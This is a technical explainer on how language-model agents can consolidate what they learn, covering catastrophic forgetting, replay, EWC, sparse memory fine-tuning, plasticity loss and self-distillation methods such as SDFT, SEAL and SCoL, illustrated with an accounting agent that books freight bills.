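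A network with two weights is enough to show the cause. Suppose it gives every bird a score of *b* for "can fly" and adds *p* if the bird is a penguin. After training only on robins, *b* = 1 and *p* = 0, so the network predicts that penguins can fly. Training on penguins alone then lowers both weights by the same amount, because they contribute equally to the error, and stops at *b* = 0.5 and *p* = −0.5. The penguin's score is now correct at 0, but the robin's has fallen to 0.5. If robins stay in the training data, their errors raise *b* back to 1 while *p* falls to −1, the only values that fit both birds.

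A freight bill, like a penguin, is an exception within its category. It has a supplier and an amount like any other bill, but the firm dates it by when the goods were unloaded. If the firm trained its agent overnight on only Monday's freight bills, the agent might start looking for an unloading date on bills for legal fees.

Giving the penguin entirely separate weights would avoid the damage, but then the network couldn't apply anything it had learned about birds to penguins. Similarly, adding a note to a notes file can't damage the old notes, but the new note doesn't generalise on its own.

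In a later paper, McClelland attributes the interference to new information that conflicts with what the network has already learned. This matters for language models because they have already learned so much. For example, a rule that follows from ordinary accounting should be easier to add to a model than one that contradicts it.

### What neuroscientists dispute

The most disputed part of the theory is the handover from the hippocampus to the neocortex. Moscovitch and Gilboa (2022), in *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?*, argue that it may never happen for detailed memories. People with hippocampal damage often lose the details of events, however old, but keep their general knowledge. Brain scans also show that the hippocampus is active when healthy people recall specific events from long ago. Moscovitch and Gilboa conclude that theories built on a handover,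 including complementary learning systems, need to be changed or discarded. They prefer the term "memory systems reorganization", in which detailed and general versions of a memory exist together and keep changing.

They also point out that people whose hippocampus was damaged around birth can finish high school even though they remember few events from their own lives. The neocortex must therefore be able to acquire a good deal of general knowledge without a normal fast-learning hippocampus to train it.

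Animal experiments give conflicting evidence on whether older memories still depend on the hippocampus. Park and Kaang describe studies in which rats that lost the hippocampus more than a week after learning to fear a place still feared it. In another study, switching off part of the hippocampus impaired memories more than six months old. The dispute doesn't affect the penguin result, which concerns how networks learn and would hold even if the hippocampus never transferred any memories.

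### Five jobs

The table divides consolidation into five jobs and shows who or what does each one for a deployed language model. It assumes the usual arrangement of fixed weights and some form of external memory.

| Job | What happens now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to keep | The model notes what seems useful | Evidence of which notes helped later |
| Abstracting it | The model usually summarises one session at a time | Regular comparison of many sessions |
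| Writing it | The harness saves text outside the model | A route from that text into the weights |
| Protecting what is already stored | The weights stay fixed | A way to protect old abilities while the weights change |
| Checking the result | Usually nothing, unless the task comes with a test | A test of every lasting change, on old cases as well as new ones |

How often something happens is a poor guide to whether it is worth remembering. A mistake in the year-end accounts may matter more than two hundred routine freight bills. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) updated complementary learning systems theory partly to deal with this, in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* They point out that replay lets a brain give experiences that matter for its goals more weight than their frequency alone would. An assistant that writes a note on Monday evening has to guess what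 will matter. If the firm also kept the full record of the session, it could choose again after the audit, when it knew which entries had caused trouble.

Abstraction is the part of consolidation that existing systems come closest to doing without changing their weights. Karten's harness and ArcMemo both do some of it, but they are research systems, and they store their results as text that the model has to find and apply in later sessions. Training could write those results into the weights, and adapters for doing this have existed for years, but ordinary assistants have no process for deciding when to train and on what.

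Fixed weights preserve what an AI system has already learned, but they don't solve the problem of protecting old memories during further learning. A brain has to do this, and a computer model by Sebastian Onasch and colleagues suggests one way it might. A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites. SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary from the research cluster that one of the researchers belongs to, explains that inhibitory signals in the model determine which branches can change in a given context, while the others keep their connections. A neuron can therefore take part in several overlapping memories, each through different branches. The simulated network could recall a stored pattern from part of it, and it used sounds to tell apart images that looked the same.

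According to The Transmitter's *How brains prevent 'catastrophic forgetting'* (2026), the mechanism still needs experimental confirmation. Experiments on mice support a link between inhibition and protection. *Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability* (Marcos, 2026) reports that less inhibition in one part of the hippocampus helped mice tell similar experiences apart later, but made their memories more open to interference. More inhibition made memories stable, but the mice could no longer distinguish similar experiences. Similarly, an AI agent with too much protection might keep its payroll skills but never learn to treat freight differently.

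Complementary learning systems theory has no separate step for checking what was learned. The brain may get a chance to correct errors when a reminder makes an old memory changeable again, a process called reconsolidation. Engineers can do better because they can test a system after training and, unlike a brain, restore it to an earlier version. Before training the agent on freight bills, the firm could set aside some freight and payroll cases, test the agent on both afterwards, and go back to the saved copy if either result was bad.

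### A core model with two memories

The position paper *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin et al., 2026) proposes a design that would do most of these jobs. The design combines a trained core model with two separate memories. Working memory holds whatever the current task needs, including instructions, retrieved records and the model's own reasoning. Long-term memory holds facts and experiences from earlier sessions.

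The system would work in two modes. While dealing with the outside world, it would learn in context, save useful experience to long-term memory and retrieve it when needed. Occasionally, after building up enough experience, it would replay its records, train the core model on what they had in common, and compress and reorganise them. At the importing firm, the freight rule would be a saved note for some months, until training on hundreds of bills let the core model date freight correctly without the note.

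Dorovatas and colleagues argue that neither external records nor further training is enough alone. If the model is frozen, its external records grow without limit or the system compresses them so much that it loses something important. Constant training makes the model forget what it learned earlier. They reason that training less often would give the model fewer chances to forget, though they accept that some risk would remain. This is plausible, but they report no experiment with a complete system. The model would also have more new material to learn in each update, so total forgetting might not fall by much.

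The best form for long-term memory is also unsettled. Any model can read plain text, but plain text does little to help a system generalise. Saved keys and values are harder to move to a different model, but in one experiment that Dorovatas and colleagues cite, they helped a model reuse old reasoning on related problems better than summaries did. A separate neural network could store experience most compactly and generalise from it best, but its contents would share weights, so the problem of forgetting would move from the core model to the memory.

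The least developed part is deciding what to save, when to retrieve it and when to train, which a person or a learned procedure has to do. Dorovatas and colleagues list possible rules, such as acting when the memory is full, but they regard a system that learns such control for itself as a separate research problem. They also suggest that the system could compress or delete records of experiences once the core model has absorbed them. If Moscovitch and Gilboa are right, brains don't do this with detailed memories, and the firm would have good reason not to do it either. A model trained on hundreds of freight bills might learn the rule but lose the details of the bill about the ship that took two days to unload.

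### When the brain is a useful guide

*Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, 2017) points out that AI researchers have often borrowed from neuroscience, sometimes without acknowledging it. Dharshan Kumaran, a neuroscientist at DeepMind, told R&D World that complementary learning systems theory had inspired parts of the company's Atari-playing networks. The programs kept recent play in a buffer, which Kumaran compares to the hippocampus, and mixed old episodes with new ones during training. This helped them learn more from each game and kept one run of similar experiences from dominating. The method, called replay, is now a standard part of training. The theory was useful here because engineers could draw a specific, testable recommendation from it.

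The brain's timetable is a worse guide for AI systems. The brain has to consolidate a memory before the hippocampal record fades, but a file on a disk doesn't fade. The firm could mix Monday's bills with ten thousand old ones and train on the whole set several times in one night. It would still need to change the weights in small steps, but the theory doesn't imply that this has to take 15 years.

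In other cases, AI researchers borrow little more than a name from neuroscience. Calling the context window "working memory" suggests that its contents disappear when someone changes the subject, but they don't. One framework for self-updating models uses the name "sleep" for overnight training, but the name doesn't help an engineer choose training examples or notice damage from the training.

The work on dendrites falls somewhere in between. It suggests a specific idea, letting the context determine which weights can change, but SyNergy says only that this could inspire new methods for artificial networks. The neurons in a standard language model have no dendritic branches to switch on and off. For the idea to guide design, someone would have to build an equivalent and show that it reduces forgetting in a language model more than mixing old examples with new ones does.

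## Why does training on new material damage old knowledge, and what prevents it?

Forgetting can be more severe than in the network that learned about penguins and then got other animals wrong. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network the 17 sums that add one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, and then the 17 sums that add two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the network's score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% within ten, and to zero after 15.

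People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but more slowly than neural networks do. In an experiment from 1959, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually.

### Two tasks that share two weights

The cause was the same as with the penguin: both sets of sums used the same weights, and the second round of training corrected only errors on the new ones. We can calculate the damage in a network that multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results:

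answer = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Task A is payroll, with inputs 3 and 1, and task B is freight, with inputs 1 and 1. The correct answer is 3 for both. After training on payroll, the weights are *w₁* = 1 and *w₂* = 0, so the network gets payroll right but outputs 1 for freight. We now train it on freight alone. At each step, gradient descent multiplies the freight error by each input and by a step size of 0.25, then adds the result to that input's weight.

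| Steps on freight | w₁ | w₂ | Freight (should be 3) | Payroll (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Many | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Every step that improves freight does twice as much damage to payroll. In general,

change in A's answer = step size × error on B × (x_A · x_B)

The last factor, 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4, measures how much the two tasks overlap. If it were zero, we could train on freight for ever without affecting payroll. French argued in the early 1990s that overlap was the main cause of catastrophic forgetting, and most early remedies tried to reduce it, for instance by letting only a few units respond to each input. This reduced forgetting but made the networks worse at generalising.

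The toy network forgets even though it could get both tasks right with *w₁* = 0 and *w₂* = 3. Training on freight alone can't reach these weights because it always raises both weights by the same amount.

### Mixing in old examples

If we alternate freight with payroll, the payroll errors push *w₁* down three times as hard as *w₂*, and the network does settle at 0 and 3. This is replay, which also worked for the penguin. It is simple and effective, but it requires keeping the old examples and training on them again. A firm that adapts an open model usually doesn't have the original training data.

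Kanan argues in *Continual Learning Beyond Forgetting* that the real constraint on replay for today's large models is computation rather than storage, the traditional objection. Suppose the importing firm trained its agent once a month on the new bills and all the earlier ones. After five years it would have done 1 + 2 + … + 60 = 1,830 months' worth of training instead of 60. Replaying a fixed number of old bills per session would limit the computation, but each old bill would then come up less and less often, and a rule that matters only at year-end might hardly come up at all.

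### Protecting the weights that matter

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) replaces the old examples with a record of which weights they depended on. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it at DeepMind. While the network learns task B, training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

Here *L_B* is the error on task B, *θᵢ* is a weight, and *θ\*_A,ᵢ* is its value after task A. *Fᵢ*, the Fisher information, measures how sharply the error on task A rises when that weight moves. The second term pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most for task A. *λ* sets the overall stiffness. This penalty follows from Bayes' rule. Training on task A makes some settings of the weights more probable than others, and this probability distribution becomes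 the starting point for task B. EWC approximates the distribution with a separate bell curve around each old weight.

In the toy network, if we measure error as half the squared difference from the correct answer, *Fᵢ* is the square of the payroll input, so *F₁* = 9 and *F₂* = 1. With a very small *λ*, training on freight now ends near *w₁* = 1.2 and *w₂* = 1.8. Freight is right, and payroll is 5.4 instead of 7. With *λ* = 1, payroll is 4.26, but freight gets stuck at 2.05. Equally stiff springs would not help, because both weights would again move by the same amount. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real network, where a uniform penalty reduced the damage to the old task but kept the network from learning the new one well.

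EWC penalizes changes to each weight separately and doesn't account for the fact that lowering *w₁* could make up for raising *w₂*, so it doesn't find the weights that solve both tasks. A large network has more ways to avoid this problem. Many settings of its weights solve the same task equally well, so there is probably a good solution for task B close to the old weights.

EWC worked on some hard tests. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently, and its error rate grew only modestly as the tasks accumulated. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, with one point for each game played at human level. Agents without EWC never got above one point in total, while those with it learned several games. The penalty alone didn't produce this result, since the agents also kept a separate replay memory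 for each game and a few game-specific weights.

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025) repeated the shuffled-digit test and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting, though it slightly slows learning. EWC does much worse on Split-MNIST, where each task covers different digits. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) compared eight methods on Split-MNIST. EWC and the others that get no signal about the current task all forgot a lot, while methods in which such a signal strongly influences the weights forgot nothing. A network that can tell which task it is doing can use different weights for each, but EWC has to find one set that works for all of them.

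### Giving new lessons their own weights

In the toy network, we could freeze both weights and add a third that only freight uses. At *w₃* = 2, both answers are right. LoRA adapters apply this idea to language models.

Adapters protect old knowledge only partly. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) reports that training all the weights of a 7-billion-weight Llama model on mathematics substantially lowered its scores on three general tests. It leaves LoRA out of that comparison because adapters are removable. But the firm needs the agent to do payroll while the freight adapter is loaded, and the adapter can still change how the agent handles payroll and everything else. If the firm removes the adapter, the agent loses the freight rule.

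Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured this damage and proposed a more selective method. They replaced one feedforward block of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, as in attention, but these are trained weights that stay in the model. For each token, the layer runs four lookups in parallel, each finding the 32 keys that best match a query and mixing their values.

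A new fact therefore touches only a small part of the table. Training every slot it touches still causes a good deal of forgetting, because some of those slots help with grammar or whole subjects. To find the ones specific to the new fact, Lin and colleagues borrowed a formula that search engines use to pick out a document's characteristic words:

score = share of lookups in this batch × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

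*N* is the number of batches of general text, here 1,000, and *n* is how many of them used the slot. A slot that all 1,000 batches used scores zero, however much it is used now, because log 1 = 0. A slot that only nine used has a multiplier of 4.6. Training then changes the values of the 500 top-scoring slots and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

Lin and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each from a batch of paraphrases, then tested it on general-knowledge questions from another collection, NaturalQuestions. Scores on those questions fell by 89% after training all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned at least as many of the new facts. The choice of slots mattered as well as their number, since the model learned about as much but forgot more when the researchers picked the busiest slots without checking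 them against general text.

These percentages come from a small model that wasn't good at the questions even before the new training, when the version without a memory layer scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions. The test also involved only facts, which a notes file handles well, and Lin and colleagues regard skills such as coding as the important next step. Ordinary models don't have memory layers, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them after a model's main training. It again found rapid learning with little forgetting, while a model learned less when all its weights were trained, and its mathematical reasoning was badly damaged.

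### Do large models still have the problem?

In *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (February 2026), the AI researcher Stephanie Chan lists catastrophic forgetting as "less of an issue now" for three reasons: larger models have more capacity and less interference, adapters limit what training can change, and companies replay data from earlier training. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* adds that companies train a language model in several very different stages, from predicting web text to reinforcement learning, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out what the model learned in the one before.

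Size helps partly because it reduces the overlap between corrections for different tasks. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.01, so a correction along one barely affects the other. Measurements in wider networks show less overlap. Some forgetting is also less complete than it looks. Infinite Faculty cites several studies in which the earlier layers kept most of the information about an old task, and retraining the output layers was enough to recover it.

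This is good evidence that experts can add new training without ruining a large model if they choose the data carefully. It is weaker evidence about an agent that learns from one correction at a time, which is closer to what Lin and colleagues tested. But their model was tiny by current standards, and a leading model would probably have lost less of its old knowledge.

### When a network stops learning well

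A network can lose the ability to learn new things even if it keeps everything it knows. Tests of old knowledge won't detect this decline, called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated it by training an image network on a long series of equally hard tasks, each of which required telling two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. Early on, the network could get up to 88% right. By the 2,000th task, it learned little better than a simple linear network, or worse, at every step size tried.

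The decline tended to come with growing weights and many dormant units, which give almost no output whatever the input. In a common type of unit, zero output also means zero gradient, so training can't revive it. Dohare and colleagues found that pulling all the weights gently towards zero helped, but their own method, continual backpropagation, worked best. It regularly gives new random weights to a few little-used units, and networks trained with it kept learning for thousands of tasks.

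This remedy conflicts with the remedies for forgetting. EWC limits changes to important weights, while continual backpropagation frees capacity by resetting units that seem unimportant. It could therefore erase a unit that the agent needs only for the year-end accounts, since that unit might seem unimportant for the other eleven months.

Plasticity loss also occurs in language models, at least small ones. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned, then threw the copy away. The two smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese immediately after the first round. The largest improved by more than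 1.5% before it, too, began to decline. The decline began after roughly

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

blocks of training, where *P* is the number of weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. Three of the smaller models eventually lost plasticity even when all the languages were mixed together throughout, so abrupt changes of subject can't be the whole cause. The researchers also measured weight growth, dormant units and the behaviour of attention, but none of these explained the decline in every model.

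They conclude that scale postpones the problem but doesn't prevent it. For a model with a billion weights, the formula puts the onset at 1.8 trillion tokens, which fits an earlier finding that such models became harder to adapt after training on more than 2 trillion. For a trillion weights, it gives about 540 trillion tokens, far more than the tens of trillions that leading models are trained on. This second estimate is rough because a model that size is 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment. If it is even approximately right, forgetting is a more urgent problem than plasticity loss for the agents companies use today.

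### Staying close to the original model

How the training data is produced also affects how much a model forgets. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce answers someone else has written. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods by teaching a 3-billion-weight model mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, then testing it on unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, the model improved at the new task and lost almost nothing elsewhere. Supervised training could reach similar scores on the new task, but the model forgot much more.

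To explain the difference, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for something that predicted forgetting under both methods. The best predictor was how far the model's answers had moved from the original model's answers on the new task. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ_y π₀(y) log[π₀(y) / π(y)]

where *π₀(y)* is the probability that the original model gives answer *y*, and *π(y)* is the probability after training. Suppose that goods came off the ship in March but the invoice says April. The agent can give the right month as "March" or "03", and the accountant who writes the training examples always uses "03".

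| Answer | Before training | After ideal reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "March" (right) | 60% | 74.25% | 1% |
| "03" (right) | 20% | 24.75% | 98% |
| "April" (wrong) | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.43 | 2.74 |

Both trained agents are right 99% of the time, but the supervised one has moved more than six times as far from the original model. Most of that change was in how it writes the month, which the task didn't require. Reinforcement learning mostly removed the wrong answer and kept the balance between the right ones. In a simplified setting, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning converges on the successful solution closest to the original model, which is the "razor" in their paper's title.

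The researchers ran their closest tests on a small image network. Given a picture of a digit, it could name any digit of the same parity, so many different sets of answers were equally correct. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (*R²* = 0.96), compared with 58% for changes in the weights, scaled by their Fisher information much as in EWC's penalty. The researchers then used supervised training on the correct answers closest to the original network's. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so supervised training isn't harmful in itself.

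In another comparison, the language model's forgetting depended more on whether it learned from its own answers than on whether it was penalised for mistakes. Training the model only on its own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. The firm could do something similar by having the agent post old freight bills several times and training it on the versions the accountant accepts.

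The relationship was weaker in language models (*R²* = 0.71), and the largest model in the study, which controlled a robot arm, had 7 billion weights. Nobody has yet explained why moving further on one task should damage others. Reinforcement learning also works only if the agent sometimes succeeds. If the agent never books freight by unloading date, there is nothing to reward, and it is very unlikely to guess that the ledger code for Halvorsen is K7. Someone has to supply facts like these, and supplying them as training answers brings back the risk of forgetting.

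### Does in-context learning protect the weights?

A model that can learn in context may need smaller or better-targeted changes to its weights. Chan presented results on this idea at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, in a talk titled *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*. According to the abstract, a model that uses its context can infer more accurately which task it is doing, and training can then change the weights that belong to that task. The abstract gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

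The toy network shows how this could work if it has a third input that is zero for payroll and signals when the task is freight. The weight on this input starts at zero, and training on freight changes all three weights. If the signal has strength 1, freight ends up right and payroll is wrong by 2.67 instead of 4. With a signal of strength 3, payroll is wrong by only 0.73, because most of the correction goes to the third weight. This is a mild version of what the best methods did on Split-MNIST, except that a language model could work out the signal from the text it is given.

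In-context learning is also subject to interference. Kang and colleagues found that Llama retained a pattern through hundreds of steps of other material, but *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) shows mathematically that tasks in the same context can distort one another's answers. Longer contexts reduce the distortion caused by noise, but not the distortion caused by differences between the tasks. An agent that confused payroll with freight in its context could send a correction to the wrong weights.

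Learning in context can also reduce learning in the weights. Gradient descent changes weights in proportion to the error. If a note in the context already leads the agent to book a freight bill correctly, there is almost no error, so training on that bill does little damage to old knowledge but also adds almost nothing new to the weights. Self-distillation avoids this problem by training the model to give the same answers without the note as it gives with it.

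## How can what was learned in context be written into the weights?

Consolidating a fact takes more than training on a text that states it, because a fact is often less usable in the weights than in the context window. Suppose the importing firm trains its agent overnight on the sentence "Halvorsen's ledger code is K7." The next day, the agent can probably give Halvorsen's code, but it may have to guess if the accountant asks which carrier has the code K7. It could easily answer both questions if the sentence were in its context.

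### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed how severe this can be. They invented facts about fictitious people, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and used them to fine-tune GPT-3. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small dataset.) After training on sentences that put the description before the name, GPT-3 produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. Including 30 paraphrases of each fact in the training data didn't help, since they all kept the same order.

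GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. Models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the context.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes the problem partly to next-token prediction. With that objective, the sentence about Halvorsen trains a model to produce "K7" after "Halvorsen" but never "Halvorsen" after "K7". In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, the second time in reverse order but with names left intact. These models did far better on reversed questions.

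### The same material in the context and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either in its context or through fine-tuning. When the material was facts about invented celebrities, the model could reverse them (inferring "B is A" from "A is B") almost perfectly in context but almost never after fine-tuning.

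They then made up a small world of 110 categories of animals and objects, using nonsense words throughout so that earlier training couldn't help. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". Given 2,200 short articles about this world, the model had to reverse facts and draw conclusions, such as that gruds are rony if gruds are abmes and abmes are rony. In-context learning again did better overall, but by a smaller margin. Fine-tuning alone managed some reversals this time, perhaps because the model could also work out the answer from related facts.

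The remedy was to have the model reason in context and then train it on the results. The researchers asked a model to restate each sentence in several ways, including in reverse. They also put the whole dataset in its context and asked what followed from each article combined with the others. Fine-tuning on the original texts plus these additions often did better than in-context learning. Restatements can help a great deal, but they have to include the forms that later questions will need. For the ledger code, the firm could add "K7 is Halvorsen's code" to the training data.

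Making each sentence of these enlarged articles a separate training example also helped. When a restatement comes right after the original, the model can predict it from the context, so it learns little from it.

The pattern was different in a preliminary experiment where the model had to learn a skill, an invented procedure for transforming formulas that was loosely modelled on differentiation. In-context learning did better than fine-tuning with few examples, but more examples improved fine-tuning and hardly helped in-context learning. If this holds for other skills, an agent with thousands of old bills has more reason to train on them than an agent with one correction has to train on that correction.

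### Training a model to act as if it had read the text

Context distillation trains a model to answer without a text as it would answer with that text in its context. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the text. Another copy, the student, doesn't. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the goal as

minimise over θ′ the average over x of KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ′(y | x) )

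Here *c* is the text, *x* a question and *y* an answer. The teacher has the original weights *θ*, and training adjusts the student's weights *θ′*, which start out equal to *θ*. KL, the divergence that predicted forgetting in the reinforcement learning experiments, is zero when the teacher and student give every answer the same probability.

Suppose that, with the freight rule in its context, the agent dates a bill to March with a probability of 90% and to April with 10%. Without the rule, it gives March 20% and April 80%. The divergence is

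0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15

Training brings this down towards zero, and the agent then no longer needs the rule in its context for this bill. But if it trains on only one bill, it might learn to say "March" every time, so researchers usually have a model write many different questions about the text.

Distillation doesn't require people to write example answers, because the teacher supplies them. The student also learns the probabilities the teacher assigns to all the alternatives, which contain more information than a single correct answer. But if the teacher's interpretation of the text is wrong, the student will learn the same error. For example, distillation would have trained GPT-5.1's mistakes on *CL-bench* into its weights.

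### Learning from its own attempts

In the usual form of context distillation, the teacher writes the answers and the student learns to reproduce them. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) let the student write the answers instead. In their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the student attempts a task without seeing an expert's solution. The teacher, which has the solution in its context, then computes probabilities for every token of the student's attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

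This helps because the student gets corrections for its own mistakes. If the importing firm trained its agent only on perfect postings, the agent would never learn what to do after misreading a date halfway through. The targets also stay closer to what the model already does, which should reduce forgetting. In a test on calling software tools, the model solved 42% of tasks alone and 100% as the teacher, with a solution to each task in its context. The teacher's answers had a divergence of 0.68 from the original model's, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the experts' solutions. Students trained on answers the teacher had written did better than students trained with ordinary fine-tuning but worse than those trained with SDFT, so the quality of the teacher doesn't fully explain SDFT's advantage.

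The test of facts used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, which were too recent for the model, Qwen2.5-7B, to know. After training on the articles themselves, the model answered only 9% of questions with every detail right. Fine-tuning on questions and answers about the articles raised this to 80%, and SDFT raised it to 89%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, fine-tuning scored 80% and SDFT 98%. This is encouraging because indirect questions require the model to use a fact in a form it didn't practise. But the original model did slightly better when the researchers put the right article into its context for each question, scoring 91% on the direct questions and 100% on the indirect ones. A firm with a reliable search would therefore gain little accuracy from SDFT, though it would no longer need to run the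 search or use space in the context for the articles.

To test skills, Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. With SDFT, the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning its performance on a task fell as soon as training moved on. SDFT can also train a model on answers alone without damaging its reasoning. When the researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical answers without working, ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its reasoning, while SDFT raised its accuracy to 43.7%.

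SDFT depends on in-context learning, so it works better with more capable models. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with SDFT than with fine-tuning, but a 7-billion-parameter model did four points better and a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better. SDFT took about four times as long as fine-tuning. It also sometimes taught the student to begin with "Based on the text..." when there was no text, because the teacher's answers began that way. The researchers stopped this by leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of training.

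Two later papers examine the trade-off between learning and remembering. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) argues mathematically that self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning differ little when a model learns a single task, which would make retention the main benefit of SDFT. The gains of four and seven points suggest that the theory does not fully describe what happens in practice. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that SDFT treats the teacher as the complete solution, and so favours new learning as strongly as this kind of method can. A firm that cared more about keeping old abilities might want to move the student only part of the way towards the teacher.

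### Models that prepare their own lessons

SDFT needs an expert's solution or a set of questions, whereas SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trains a model to write its own study material. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", usually a list of statements that follow from it. A LoRA adapter is trained on the passage and the list, and the updated model then answers questions without seeing the passage. For each of 50 passages, the researchers had the model write five self-edits and kept the one that led to the best answers. They then trained the model to write more self-edits like those, and repeated the process once.

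The researchers tested SEAL with Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions. The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding the model's self-edits raised this to 39.7% before it had learned to write them well and 47.0% afterwards. That was slightly better than adding study material from the much larger GPT-4.1, which gave 46.3%. SEAL scored 43.8% when trained on 200 passages together.

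Much of the gain may come from the kind of text the model is asked to write. When Zweiger and colleagues told the model to rewrite the passage in several ways, it scored 49.4% without any of SEAL's reinforcement learning, more than SEAL had achieved with lists of implications. Reinforcement learning then raised the score for rewriting to 55.6%. But it takes a lot of computation, because the software has to train and test an updated model to judge each self-edit, which took 30 to 45 seconds.

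SEAL was also tested on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Each self-edit specified how to make more examples from the puzzle's own, such as by rotating them, and settings such as the learning rate. In 40 attempts at eight puzzles, a small Llama model succeeded 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before it had learned to make these choices. It never succeeded with the examples in its context alone. But the researchers had picked puzzles that this kind of training could solve, and each update had to work for only one puzzle, so the result is little evidence of whether a skill would last.

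To test retention, Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on eight passages one after another. Its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse but didn't collapse. SEAL's reward had depended only on the current passage, so nothing in its training discouraged forgetting.

### A hundred updates in a row

*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty for forgetting. In its method, SCoL, the model chooses which of its layers to update rather than writing the study material. It reads a passage and lists up to ten of its 28 layers, and the software trains adapters in those layers and merges them into the model. The updated model then reads the next passage and chooses again.

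To teach the model to choose well, the researchers tried ten lists for each passage and scored every resulting model by

reward = accuracy on this passage − λ × average loss of accuracy on earlier passages

They applied the best update and went on to the next passage. After 50 passages, they went back to the starting model and trained it to prefer the kinds of choices that had scored well, so that it would choose better throughout the next run.

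After two such rounds, they tested the model on 100 new SQuAD passages in sequence. The table shows its accuracy right after each update and its accuracy on earlier passages after the final update.

| Method | Right after each update | After all 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL's updates, one after another | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| SCoL without the penalty (λ = 0) | 34.3% | 14.6% |
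| SCoL with the penalty (λ = 1) | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

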